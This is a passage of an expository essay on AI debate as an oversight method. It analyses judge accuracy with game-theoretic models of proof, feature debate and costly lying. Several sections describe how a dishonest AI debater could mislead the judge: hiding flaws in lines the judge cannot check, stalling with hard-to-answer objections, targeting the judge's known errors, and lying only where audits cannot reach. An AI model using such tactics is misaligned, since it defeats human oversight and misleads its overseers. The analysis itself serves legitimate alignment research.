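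Lipman's proof has the same structure. Suppose the debate were going to end in a false conclusion. Some debater would prefer the true one, and that debater gets a turn. The claim the judge has provisionally accepted by then has met its burden of proof, and meeting that burden rules out any state whose evidence set is strictly contained in the claim's own. If that claim is false, refutability therefore gives the debater a piece of evidence that both refutes it and meets the burden of proof for the true claim. Nobody can then overturn the true claim. The debater would gain by presenting this evidence, so the false conclusion cannot be an equilibrium.

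The receipts for 2 million prove only that profits were at least that high. The judge can settle on exactly 2 million because a debater who wanted a higher figure would have shown more receipts if there were any. The judge couldn't reason like this with a lone speaker of unknown motives. A speaker who showed receipts for 1 million might want a high figure and have nothing more to show, or might want a low figure and be hiding the rest, so the judge would need proof of the exact amount. When the debaters' preferences conflict, the judge needs much less proof and doesn't need to know which debater wants what. Lipman and Seppi describe the amount of proof needed as surprisingly small, because somebody will always have an incentive to correct a mistake.

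AI debate meets the condition on preferences automatically, but the debaters compete only over the verdict, so the result guarantees only a correct verdict. If profits of 2 million and 3 million led to the same verdict, neither debater would gain by correcting a judge who mistook one figure for the other.

Cheap talk fails the other condition because every message is available in every state. All the evidence sets are therefore the same, so no message meets the burden of proof for one state while ruling out another.

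### One check on a hundred lines

A judge might do the checking and use the debaters only to learn what to check. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a lawyer claims that two witnesses' testimonies have serious inconsistencies, and the judge can investigate at most one of the witnesses.

Suppose an answer rests on an argument of 100 lines. With probability 1/2, the answer is right and every line is true. Otherwise, the answer is wrong and exactly one line is false. The judge has time to check one line.

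Without help, the judge can only pick a line at random, reject the answer if the line is false and accept it otherwise. The judge then accepts every right answer but rejects only 1 in 100 of the wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 50.5%.

If we add an opponent who wins when the judge rejects the answer, the judge can ask it to name a line and check only that one. The judge will then be right every time, because the opponent does best to name the false line if the answer is wrong and can only name a true line if the answer is right.

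The opponent can still name any line in either state. If the judge took its word that line 37 was false, the two-debater result would apply again and the opponent would be no use. But the judge now checks the line the opponent names, and the result of that check depends on the state. It also matters who chooses the line, because the debater defending the answer would always choose a true one, and a judge who followed its advice would be right only half the time.

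In practice, the opponent may miss the flaw and the check may go wrong. Let s be the probability that the opponent finds the false line when there is one, and let e be the probability that the check gives the wrong result. If the opponent misses the flaw, it names a true line. The judge's accuracy is then

(1/2)(1 − e) + (1/2)[s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e].

The part before the plus sign covers right answers, which the judge accepts unless the check errs. The part after it covers wrong answers. If the opponent has found the flaw, the judge rejects the answer as long as the check works. If the opponent has missed it, the judge can reject the answer only by mistaking a true line for a false one. The whole expression simplifies to

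1/2 + s(1 − 2e)/2.

Without the debate, the judge could apply the same unreliable check to a line picked at random. This is like having an opponent who finds the flaw 1 time in 100, so s is 0.01. If the check errs 10% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 50.4%.

| Chance that the opponent finds the flaw | Accuracy with debate | Gain over the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 39.6 points |
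| 50% | 70% | 19.6 points |
| 0% | 50% | −0.4 points |

An opponent who never finds the flaw is slightly worse than no opponent, because it always sends the judge to a true line.

When the opponent finds the flaw half the time, the answer is 83% likely to be wrong if the line appears false, but only 64% likely to be right if the line appears true, since the opponent may have missed the flaw. A debate without a successful objection is therefore weaker evidence than one in which the judge upholds an objection.

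The gain also depends on what the judge believed beforehand. Suppose that 90 out of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all of them is right 90% of the time. If the opponent always finds the flaw and the check errs 10% of the time, a judge who follows the check is also right 90% of the time. The accuracy is the same as in the top row of the table, but here the debate has added nothing to it. The judge does learn something from a failed check, which raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 10% to 50%, but this does not make the verdicts more accurate.

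### Forged evidence, mistaken checks and missing refutations

The possibility of forgery weakens evidence but doesn't necessarily make it worthless. In Lipman's example, a house deed that could be forged proves only that the person named on it has owned a home or that somebody has committed forgery. The deed still rules out states in which neither is true.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be correct and that Debater 1 has a genuine document whenever A is correct. When A is wrong, Debater 1 produces a convincing forgery with probability f. A judge who sides with A if there is a document, and with B otherwise, will be right with probability 1 − f/2. That is 90% if one forgery attempt in five succeeds, and 50% if they all do.

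This is a serious problem for text debates. A debater can write out a guest register whether or not the register exists, so the text becomes evidence only once the judge, or a program the judge trusts, finds the register independently. Even a document therefore usually has to be checked, and the check has its own error rate.

The judge also has to recognise a proof or a false line. The formula assumes that the check is equally reliable whichever line the opponent names, which makes debate look more reliable than it may be. Suppose that the judge always mistakes 5 particular true lines for false ones and gets all the others right. The judge's average error is only about 5%. But an opponent who knows about these lines will name one of them whenever the answer is right, and the judge will reject every right answer. The judge will also reject every wrong answer, so the accuracy is 50%. The judge's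 average error rate can therefore be very misleading, because the accuracy of debate depends on how often the judge errs on the lines that a capable opponent would choose.

Milgrom and Roberts's result does not remove this difficulty. Opposed interests can make up for a judge who doesn't understand the debaters' strategies or know which facts matter, but not for one who mistakes a bad proof for a good one.

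The remaining assumption is that every false claim is refutable, meaning that some debater can show the judge it is false. The opponent may fail to find the flaw because the search takes too much effort. Even if it knows the flaw, it may have no evidence to show the judge, as when Debater 1 claims that the company has hidden profits. The judge then needs to put the burden of proof on Debater 1, who must be able to meet it when the claim is true. If the profits are so well hidden that neither debater can prove anything about them, no burden of proof will help.

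A wrong answer can also consist entirely of true statements. In the holiday example, everything Bob says about the weather in Bali could be true, but he leaves out the passport. Alice has to supply the missing fact, and the judge has to check her claim rather than one of Bob's. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by inventing an objection instead of having to find one in the argument.

### Questions of prediction and value

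Suppose the question is whether a guesthouse will still be in business in ten years. The debaters probably do not know the answer either, and no document available today could prove that the guesthouse will survive. They can still prove facts that bear on the question, such as when the guesthouse's lease ends or how much it owes. Each debater has good reason to reveal what the other leaves out, so the judge may end up with a better estimate. But the judge still has to decide how much each fact matters, and neither debater can be proved wrong about that.

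For a forecast about next week, a developer could wait and reward whichever debater turned out to be right. Waiting ten years to train a system is impractical, though, and a system that learns to argue honestly about next week may not do the same about the next decade.

Questions of value are harder still, because it may not be clear what would count as a check. If the traveller wants to know whether she would prefer a quiet guesthouse to a lively one, she can consult her reaction to a description of each, though this is an imperfect check because the debaters choose the descriptions. If she wants to know whether it is wrong to stay at a guesthouse that underpays its staff, the debaters can prove what the staff earn, but she can't look up whether that makes it wrong to stay there. If there is a right answer that she could be mistaken about, her reaction doesn't settle it either, and the debaters'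 claims about it are cheap talk.

Most arguments about what to do contain both claims the judge can check and claims the judge cannot. Suppose the judge can check 80 of the 100 lines perfectly and cannot check the other 20, which are value judgments or long-range predictions. If there is a flaw, it is equally likely to be in any line, and the opponent knows where it is. The outcome depends on how the judge treats an objection to an uncheckable line.

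| Judge's response to an objection to an uncheckable line | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always uphold it | 50% |
| Toss a coin | 70% |
| Always dismiss it | 90% |

If the judge always upholds such objections, the opponent will always make one, and the judge will reject every answer. If the judge decides by tossing a coin, the opponent still has an even chance of defeating a right answer. The judge does best by dismissing all such objections, because it then accepts every right answer and still rejects the 80% of wrong answers whose flaw is in a line it can check.

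But the 90% accuracy assumes that the flaw's location is random. A debater who writes the argument can choose where to put the flaw, and if it knows that the judge dismisses objections to uncheckable lines, it will use one of those lines. Accuracy then falls back to 50%. The judge could refuse any answer that depends on an uncheckable line, but that would rule out most questions of value and nearly all long-range predictions.

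## Judges who can take in only part of the evidence

A judge who can check any claim may still not have time to hear all the evidence. If the debaters cannot lie and can prove whatever they reveal, but the judge can take in only a few pieces of evidence, each debater will choose the pieces that help its own side. The judge can then still reach the wrong verdict, even though everything it hears is true.

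### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study this problem with five facts, each favoring one of two answers. The judge wants the answer that most of the facts favor. In one of their examples, Debater 1 argues that television channel A is better than channel B, and Debater 2 argues the opposite. An expert has written a report for each weekday saying which channel was better that day. Each report is equally likely to favor either channel, independently of the others, so there are 32 equally likely states. Both debaters know all five reports, but each can show only those that favor its own channel.

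If the judge had time for three reports, Debater 1 would win by producing three in favor of A and lose otherwise, but Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two. They look for the judging rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest states under each of three procedures: one debater shows both reports, each debater shows one at the same time, or Debater 2 replies after seeing Debater 1's report. The first row of the table is for comparison.

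| Who shows the two reports | Mistaken states out of 32 | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the judge picks two at random | 10 on average | 69% |
| Both debaters at the same time | 5 | 84% |
| Debater 1 alone | 4 | 88% |
| Debater 1, then Debater 2 | 3 | 91% |

When Debater 1 speaks alone, the judge's best rule is to accept A if Debater 1 shows favorable reports from two days in the Monday to Wednesday group, or from both days in the Thursday and Friday group. Any three days include two from the same group, so Debater 1 always wins when A is better. Debater 1 wins wrongly in four of the ten states where exactly two reports favor A, but would win wrongly in all ten if the judge accepted any two reports.

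Simultaneous debate does worse because Debater 2 has to guess which report it is answering. One of the best rules treats the week as a circle and gives Debater 2 the win if its day is next to Debater 1's. Suppose only Monday and Tuesday favor A. Debater 2 should answer Monday with Friday and Tuesday with Wednesday, but it doesn't know which day Debater 1 will report, so it loses half the time. Blanchenay (2010) explains in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that taking turns makes it easier for the debater with the correct answer to "corner" the other.

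The table below shows one of the best rules for taking turns, applied to weekdays. The last column follows from the second, because Debater 2 can reply with a day only if that day favors B.

| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins only by showing | Debater 1 can win this way if these days favor A |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday | Tuesday, Wednesday, Friday |
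| Wednesday | Thursday | Wednesday, Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday | Tuesday, Thursday, Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday | Monday, Thursday, Friday |

Each opening therefore works as a claim about two or three reports, although the judge sees only one of them. By showing Tuesday's report, Debater 1 in effect makes a claim about Wednesday's and Friday's as well, and Debater 2 has to disprove it. If the same replies won regardless of which report Debater 1 showed, the opening would make no claim about the other reports. The best judging rule that ignores Debater 1's choice in this way makes ten mistakes, no better than a judge who reads a single report without any debate.

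The rule in the table makes three mistakes. Debater 1 wins wrongly when only Monday and Tuesday favor A, or only Wednesday and Thursday, and loses wrongly when only Monday, Wednesday and Friday do. No rule can do better. Exactly three reports favor A in ten of the possible states. An opening that claims two days wins in three of these ten, but it also wins wrongly when only those two days favor A. An opening that claims three days wins in just one of the ten. Debater 1 has five openings. If two of them claim two days and three claim three days, Debater 1 wins in at most nine of the ten states, so there are at least three mistakes, one wrong loss and two wrong wins. Other combinations lead to at least as many.

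Under this rule, reports cannot be ranked by strength. Debater 1 wins by showing Monday if Debater 2 replies with Wednesday, and also wins by showing Wednesday if Debater 2 replies with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair of reports like this.

The judge does not have to commit to the rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium in which a judge who knows how the debaters play has no reason to depart from the rule. In that equilibrium, A is the better channel with probability 75% if Debater 2 answers Monday with Wednesday, and 20% if it answers with Tuesday. But the game has other equilibria, including a fairly natural one with seven mistakes.

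Having an opponent saves the judge just one mistake in 32 compared with hearing a single speaker, and only if the judge can apply an odd-looking table. If the rule can use only the two parts of the week, the judge makes seven mistakes with the best sequential debate but still four with a single speaker.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey's model, called feature debate, allows any number of facts and many more kinds of question. A state is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1. The true answer is a function f of these features and also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

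1. Both debaters see all the features. Each gives an answer, a₁ or a₂.
2. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N.
3. The judge knows how likely each state was beforehand, updates on the revealed features and works out the expected answer, f̂.
4. Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and Debater 2 receives the negative of this.

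The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ therefore wins. If the answers are 1 and 0 and f̂ is 0.7, Debater 1 gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer is never further than ε from the true one, so a truth-promoting debate has ε = 0. To find the equilibrium answers, they use the fact that one debater always wants to push f̂ up and the other wants to push it down. They work out where f̂ ends if the debater pushing up goes last, and where it ends if the other does. The optimal answers are those between these two values.

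If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them whatever its opponent does. With N + 1 features, the error in the worst state can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

### Three ways to run out of rounds

The worst case comes from a conjunction, a claim that several things are all true. Suppose a guesthouse can open only if it has passed three inspections, and each debater has two rounds. A guesthouse passes each inspection with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and this one has passed all three. The debater arguing that it can open shows two of the passes, while its opponent reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the color of the curtains. The judge's probability that the guesthouse can open rises from 0.001 to 0.01 after the first pass and to 0.1 after the second. Both debaters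 do best to answer 0.1, which is 0.9 away from the truth. If passes were rarer, the error would be closer to 1.

This error is large but rare. If the guesthouse had failed any inspection, the opponent would have shown the judge that inspection, and the judge would have correctly answered 0. The error of 0.9 affects only 1 guesthouse in 1,000, so the average error is 0.0009.

Debate does badly in every state on an exclusive-or question, which asks whether an odd number of features have the value 1. Suppose three switches control the light in a hallway, and the light is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and each debater again has two rounds. As long as one switch is hidden, the judge thinks the light is equally likely to be on or off. The debater who would lose if the judge saw all three switches never reveals one, and its opponent can reveal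 only two. Both debaters therefore answer 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2 because the light is either on or off, though the debate doesn't make the judge confident of a falsehood.

The judge can also swing from one confident belief to the opposite one. Suppose each switch is up only 1 time in 10, but all three happen to be up. The judge first thinks there is a 24% chance that the light is on. As the debaters reveal the switches, the estimate changes to 82%, then 10%, then 100%. All three switches are rarely up, but a judge who wrongly believed that switches are usually down would often see this pattern. In such a debate, whoever speaks last has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the order of speakers as a test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

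The last failure is stalling. Suppose each side has three rounds, and the honest debater needs two to prove that the guesthouse has a free room. The opponent reveals that a pipe burst in that room last night. A plumber fixed it before morning, but both events were unlikely, and the judge had no reason to consider either until the opponent mentioned the pipe. The judge's expected answer drops to almost 0 and stays there until the honest debater uses a round to reveal the plumber. The honest debater then has two rounds left, which is enough to prove its case, but a second objection of the same kind would leave it with only one. In general, if the case takes K rounds to prove and each of d objections takes k rounds to answer, the honest debater needs K + dk rounds. An objection that takes one round to make and five to answer is especially useful to a dishonest debater.

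### Questions that suit a short debate

Kovařík and Carey find more favorable results when the pieces of evidence are independent, given the true answer. Each piece then multiplies the odds by some factor, whatever the judge has already heard. If we take logarithms, the factors add:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Such a debate has no traps. Each debater reveals its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking makes no difference. Suppose the initial odds are even. Debater 1 has three pieces of evidence, which multiply the odds in its favor by 4, 3 and 2. Debater 2 has two pieces, which multiply the odds in its favor by 3 and 2. After one round, the odds are 4 to 3 for Debater 1, a probability of 57%. After two rounds, they are 12 to 6, or 67%. After three rounds, the judge has heard everything and reaches 80%, the correct probability given all the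 evidence.

If the debaters reveal their strongest evidence first, the judge can also put a bound on the error from ending the debate early. After two rounds, each piece of evidence Debater 1 has left can multiply the odds by at most 3, and each piece Debater 2 has left can divide them by at most 2. A judge who knows that only one relevant piece remains can conclude that the correct probability is between 50% and 86%.

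Without such a limit, many weak arguments can lose to one strong argument. Suppose Debater 1 has one piece of evidence with a factor of 4, and Debater 2 has ten pieces with a factor of 1.5 each. After one round, in which each debater presents one piece, the judge puts the probability that Debater 1 is right at 73%. With all the evidence, the judge would put it at about 6%.

The other favorable case is an answer that depends little on fine detail. Here Kovařík and Carey let each argument reveal only one binary digit of a feature, starting with the most significant. They assume that for any two states w and w′,

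|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L × (|w₁ − w′₁|/2 + |w₂ − w′₂|/4 + |w₃ − w′₃|/8 + …).

The first feature can then change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the error is at most 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after four and 1/8 after nine. Either debater can guarantee this bound by revealing the most important digits first, even if its opponent discusses only unimportant features. These exact weights aren't essential, but the judge needs to know roughly how much each feature matters.

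### A judge who asks what is missing

Kovařík and Carey's judge is naive in that it treats each revealed feature as if it came up by chance, although a debater chose to reveal it in order to win. In the inspection example, this judge learns nothing from the color of the curtains.

If the opponent talks about curtains when a single failed inspection would win it the debate, a sceptical judge would naturally conclude that it has no failed inspection to show. This is the reasoning behind unravelling, applied to an opponent. The judge can decide that the guesthouse may open unless the opponent shows a failed inspection. That rule gives the right verdict in every state, however many inspections there are, and the opponent needs only one round.

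Like Milgrom and Roberts's result, the rule depends on the debaters having opposed interests, but it also requires an opponent who knows the inspection results. Suppose the judge has seen two passes, and the opponent would overlook a failure in the third inspection 5% of the time. If the opponent shows no failure, the probability that the guesthouse passed rises from 10% to 69%, rather than to the 100% it would reach if the opponent never overlooked a failure.

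Scepticism also helps against stalling. If a pipe burst and no plumber came, the opponent can show both facts in two rounds. The judge can therefore ignore the burst pipe unless the opponent also shows that no plumber came. The honest debater then doesn't have to answer objections and can use its rounds to prove its case. Sometimes there are too many possible remedies for the opponent to rule out. The judge can then tell the opponent to choose one objection. An opponent with an unanswerable objection would choose that one, so if the honest debater can answer the chosen objection, the judge can ignore the rest.

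These rules are easier to apply in the model than in practice, because the model's judge knows exactly how each feature affects the answer, including which remedy addresses which problem. A real judge who hears an unfamiliar technical objection may not know what would count as an answer to it.

The light switches are harder. With three switches and two rounds each, the judge can announce that a debater loses if it reveals anything other than a switch while one is still hidden. The debaters will then reveal all three by the third turn. With N rounds each, this works for up to 2N switches, or four here. With five, the debaters reveal four and the judge still gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Neither debater has held back anything that would have settled the question, so the judge can't infer the answer from what they left out.

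The difference is how much evidence each side needs. One failed inspection disproves the claim that a guesthouse passed them all, but proving that the light is on, or that it is off, requires showing every switch. Putting the burden of proof on one side works only if that side, when right, can always prove its case in the time allowed. In the television example, either side needs three reports to prove its case but can show only one, so the judge still makes some mistakes.

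Real people seem to be sceptical to some extent. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University which report they would use to answer Tuesday's if Wednesday's and Thursday's were both in their favor. About 69% chose Wednesday's, although the two are equally informative. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* describes a later survey, in which a friend praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66% of the students thought it more persuasive to reply that the next musician was terrible than that the fourth was. Glazer and Rubinstein attribute this to listeners taking a more distant reply as an admission that the speaker had no closer one. Both surveys were small and informal, and the students were choosing what to say rather than judging a debate. The receivers in Sheth's experiment did have to judge, and they were not sceptical enough about silence.

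### What a ban on lying leaves out

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then check the claim and penalise the liar. Leaving them out is reasonable in their model, where both debaters know every feature and the judge can check one feature without error. One check is enough even against a debater who has lied many times, as long as one exposed lie loses the debate.

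The argument is weaker if the opponent might fail to expose a lie. Suppose a debater defending a false answer would win 30% of the time by telling the truth. If it lies, it wins unless the opponent exposes the lie. It would then win more often by lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 70%.

A ban on lying also removes a useful kind of statement. "All three inspections found no problems" is a single claim about three features, and the opponent can refute it by showing one problem. In feature debate, nobody can say this without revealing each result separately. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that allowing a similar claim would remove all the mistakes from their own example. Debater 1 names three days and claims that they all favor A, and Debater 2 wins if it can show that one of them favors B. The judge reads at most one report and is right in all 32 states, for the same reason as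 in Lipman's damages example.

Kovařík and Carey regard high-level claims as critical to the success of debate. They imagine two debaters arguing about whether an image shows a dog or a cat, when the judge can inspect only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters make increasingly specific claims until they disagree about the color of a single pixel.

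Even the light switches become manageable if a debater can make claims about intermediate steps. One debater goes along the row and states, after each switch, whether the number of raised switches so far is odd or even. If its final answer is wrong, it must have made a mistake at some step, which the opponent points out. The judge then needs to check only that switch and the debater's claims just before and after it.

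*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) generalises this method and counts how many bits the judge has to read. If a computation takes s elementary steps, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, most of them identifying the step the opponent is challenging. An answer that depends on all n bits of the input always requires at least log₂ n, so no other debate could do much better on the light switches. The paper puts the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits. For a computation of a trillion steps, about 43 bits are enough. These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the mistake.

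In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a debater says that 66 of 99 published papers are correct and support some conclusion, which the judge will accept if a majority do. If a majority do not support it, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so an opponent that checks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. If the debater had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the verdict, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The paper's rules therefore let the opponent win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors.

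## When lying costs more than telling the truth

In the two-debater result, a debater can defend a false answer with the same words as a true one, with no extra penalty or effort. But lying might risk a fine or take extra work, or a debater might have learned to avoid it. A plan that is honest in one state and a lie in the other is then worth less to the debater in the state where it is a lie, so the debaters no longer play the same game in both states.

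### From cheap talk to costly signals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model of one speaker and one listener. Each message has a literal meaning, such as "my ability is 60". A speaker of ability t who claims ability t′ incurs a cost of kC(t′, t). In the simplest case, this cost is lowest for the truth and rises ever faster as the lie grows. The parameter k scales the cost, and when k = 0, lying has no cost and the model becomes cheap talk.

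Claiming 60 now costs more for an applicant of ability 20 than for one of ability 50, so the company can learn something about an applicant's ability from the claim. Economists call such a message a costly signal.

Suppose Sally again wants the company to overestimate her by 10 points, but on a scale with no top or bottom. She loses the square of the distance between the company's estimate and the one she wants, plus k times the square of her exaggeration. If the company expects her to exaggerate by d, it subtracts d from her claim. Claiming a little more would bring the estimate closer to the one she wants but would also cost her more. The two effects balance when

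d = b/k,

where b is her bias. She exaggerates by 10 points if k is 1 and by 100 if k is 0.1. Either way, the company subtracts the right amount and learns her exact ability. Sally gains nothing from exaggerating, but she can't stop, because the company would subtract the same amount from an honest claim.

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) prove that fully revealing equilibria like this exist under broad conditions if the scale has no upper limit. On a scale that ends at 100, an applicant of ability 95 has no room to exaggerate by 10. Kartik finds that applicants low on such a scale still reveal their ability through inflated claims, while those near the top bunch together on the highest claims. The claims approach the truth as k grows, but as k shrinks towards zero, more applicants bunch and the exaggeration becomes extreme.

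*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) shows that even a tiny cost of misreporting can rule out babbling, but only where cheap talk already had an informative equilibrium. This result helps with Sally, but not with a speaker who wants the same verdict whatever the truth is.

Credulous listeners can discourage exaggeration much as lying costs do. If some listeners take Sally's claims literally, a large exaggeration makes them overestimate her by more than she wants, so she holds back. A debater has no such reason to hold back, because it never wants the judge to be less convinced.

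### A lie at a fixed price

Under the earlier rule, each debater either maintains its answer or concedes. If exactly one concedes, the other wins, and otherwise the judge tosses a coin. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and maintaining a false answer reduces a debater's payoff by c. If A is correct, Debater 1 maintains it, and the payoffs to Debaters 1 and 2 are as follows.

| | Debater 2 maintains | Debater 2 concedes |
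|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 maintains** | 1/2, 1/2 − c | 1, 0 |

If lying carries a penalty c, Debater 2 gets 1/2 − c by lying and 0 by conceding, so it concedes only if c is more than 1/2. A penalty of 0.4 lowers the liar's payoff, but both debaters still maintain their answers and the judge is right half the time, the same as with no penalty.

A gentler rule can make the judge more accurate than chance even when lying lowers a debater's payoff by only a small amount c. After a concession, the judge sides with the other debater with probability 1/2 + c and with the one who conceded with probability 1/2 − c. The debater with the false answer then does as well by conceding as by lying. If it concedes, the judge is right with probability 1/2 + c, or 60% of the time when c is 0.1. No rule for picking a winner can do better when A and B are equally likely to be correct. This is because each debater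 can still repeat the case it would have made if the other answer were correct, and doing so lowers its payoff by at most c.

A developer can get around that limit by separating the reward from the verdict. After a concession, the judge always rules for the answer that the other debater maintained, but that debater's reward is only 0.55, and the one who conceded gets 0.45. If c is 0.1, lying brings 0.4, less than the 0.45 for conceding, so the debater with the false answer concedes and the judge is always right. However, small differences in reward may have little effect on a system in training.

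So far, the penalty for lying, c, has only reduced the liar's payoff. The payoffs add up to 1 when both debaters are honest and to 1 − c when one lies, so the debate is no longer zero-sum. If the developer also adds the penalty to the opponent's payoff, Debater 1 gets 1/2 + c and Debater 2 gets 1/2 − c when Debater 2 lies. The payoffs then always add up to 1, which is equivalent to a zero-sum game because subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes them add up to 0 without changing either debater's incentives.

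Crediting the penalty to the opponent does not change when a liar concedes. For c below 1/2, the value of the game to Debater 1 is 1/2 + c if A is correct and 1/2 − c if B is. The value now depends on which answer is correct, which it never does with cheap talk, but only because of the penalty, since the verdict is still a coin toss.

The credit changes the honest debater's incentives. If c is more than 1/2, the debater earns more when its opponent lies than when its opponent concedes. Whatever c is, the debater also gains if the developer mistakes its opponent's true statement for a lie, so it has a reason to make false accusations.

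### When both sides can exaggerate

*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two informed speakers with conflicting interests whose lies cost more the further they are from the truth. Suppose the question is whether a guesthouse made a profit last year. Both debaters know the true figure, and each privately reports a figure to the judge. Debater 1 wants a verdict of "profit" and Debater 2 wants "loss". The cost of a lie is proportional to its size, and misstating the true figure by $10,000 costs as much as a win is worth.

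Babbling, where the debaters' claims carry no information and the judge ignores them, cannot be an equilibrium when lying costs more than telling the truth. A debater who is ignored gains nothing by lying, so it tells the truth to avoid the cost, and the judge then has reason to listen. But the debaters cannot both be truthful all the time either, because if the judge expected the truth from both, one of them could sometimes do better by lying.

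Full revelation is still possible. Debater 2 always reports the truth. Debater 1 reports a profit of $10,000 whenever the true profit is between zero and that amount, and otherwise reports the truth. The judge concludes that the guesthouse made a profit only if Debater 1 claims at least $10,000. If the guesthouse had made a loss, Debater 1 would lose more by making that claim than it would gain by winning, so the judge is always right.

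This equilibrium relies on the judge holding a peculiar belief. Suppose the true profit is $2,500 and Debater 1 says so, which would save it three quarters of the value of a win. Both debaters have now reported a profit of $2,500, including Debater 2, who wants the judge to find a loss. The judge must still conclude that the guesthouse probably made a loss.

Vaccari applies two standard tests to such beliefs. In the first, a judge who sees an unexpected pair of reports must assume that only one debater departed from its strategy, if that could explain the pair. The second gives the judge a small chance of misreading each report and then lets that chance shrink to zero. No equilibrium in which the judge is always right passes either test.

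Vaccari instead proposes an equilibrium in which the judge thinks better of the guesthouse when the reported figures are higher, and the debaters randomise. If the true profit is $2,500, each debater tells the truth half the time. The rest of the time, Debater 1 claims a profit of between $2,500 and $7,500, and Debater 2 claims a loss in the same range. If both report a profit, the judge believes them. If they disagree, the judge sides with whoever names the larger figure. If the true profit or loss is $5,000 or more, both debaters always tell the truth.

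These strategies make the judge right 62.5% of the time when the profit is $2,500. Half the time, Debater 2 admits the profit. In the other half, the reports conflict and the judge is right only one time in four. This seems to undermine the equilibrium, because a judge who is wrong that often should side with the smaller figure instead. A liar has to name a larger figure than a truthful opponent to win, so the smaller figure is more likely to be true.

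The same difficulty appears in the figures that *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) calculates for this type of equilibrium in an experiment. The reports conflict 60% of the time, and the judge is right 62% of the time overall. Since the judge is always right when the reports agree, the judge is right in only 22 of every 60 conflicts, fewer than the 30 expected from a coin toss.

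So it is unclear how much the judge learns in Vaccari's final equilibrium. But the results about babbling and full revelation do not depend on that equilibrium, and they imply that the judge must sometimes be wrong in any equilibrium that passes the tests.

The yes-or-no verdict is part of the problem. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet study an arbiter who can hear one or both parties to a dispute, and find that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify. Vaccari notes that in Emons and Fluet's model, where the decision can be any number, the arbiter can work out the full truth from the two exaggerated reports.

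For example, suppose each debater's payoff rises or falls by 1 for every $1,000 the judge's estimate moves, and a lie lowers it by 0.05 times the square of the lie's size in thousands of dollars. A debater heard alone exaggerates by $10,000. If the judge averages two reports, each moves the estimate only half as far, so each debater exaggerates by $5,000. With a true profit of $2,500, Debater 1 reports a profit of $7,500 and Debater 2 reports a loss of $2,500, and the average is correct. But if lying lowers Debater 2's payoff by half as much, Debater 2 exaggerates by $10,000, and the average is $2,500 too low. The judge therefore needs to know how much lying lowers each debater's payoff.

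### Where an AI debater's costs could come from

A developer could audit some debates afterwards and fine any debater found to have lied. The expected fine for a lie is the chance of exposure times the fine. To deter lying under the simple concession rule, the expected fine must be more than half the value of a win, so if the developer audits 5% of debates, the fine must be worth more than 10 wins. If the audit gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the developer will miss some liars and fine some honest debaters. The fine must then be worth more than 12.5 wins to keep the same difference between the expected fines for lying and for honesty.

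A developer can set the training penalty for lying as high as it likes. The main obstacle is that the developer must be able to find out the truth in the debates it audits, and debate is most useful on questions where it can't. A debater that could recognise those questions could lie on them without risking the penalty. The penalty would deter those lies only if the debater could not tell which questions the developer can check, or if honesty learned on checkable questions carried over to the rest.

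Keeping a false story consistent can also take work. Kartik describes a sales agent who reports a false forecast to a manager and must then adjust the supporting numbers to match. The further the forecast is from the truth, the more work this takes. An AI system may find that work very easy, so the disadvantage of lying would have to come from being caught.

Suppose the judge makes a debater's answers binding and asks 20 follow-up questions, each with a 5% chance of reaching a fact that contradicts the lie and that the judge can check. The liar then has a 64% chance of being exposed. If the only penalty for exposure is losing the debate, lying is still better than conceding, because the liar wins half of the remaining 36% of debates. An added penalty for exposure worth 0.28 of a win is enough to make conceding better.

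Binding commitments could also apply across debates. A debater that says in one debate that the guesthouse was full last night could not say in another that it was empty. This would discourage the debater from changing its story to suit the question, but it might still settle on whichever false story won the most debates.

The remaining possibility is that the debater learns an aversion to lying, which would give it a preference besides winning. People often behave as though they have such an aversion.

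### Truth-telling beyond equilibrium

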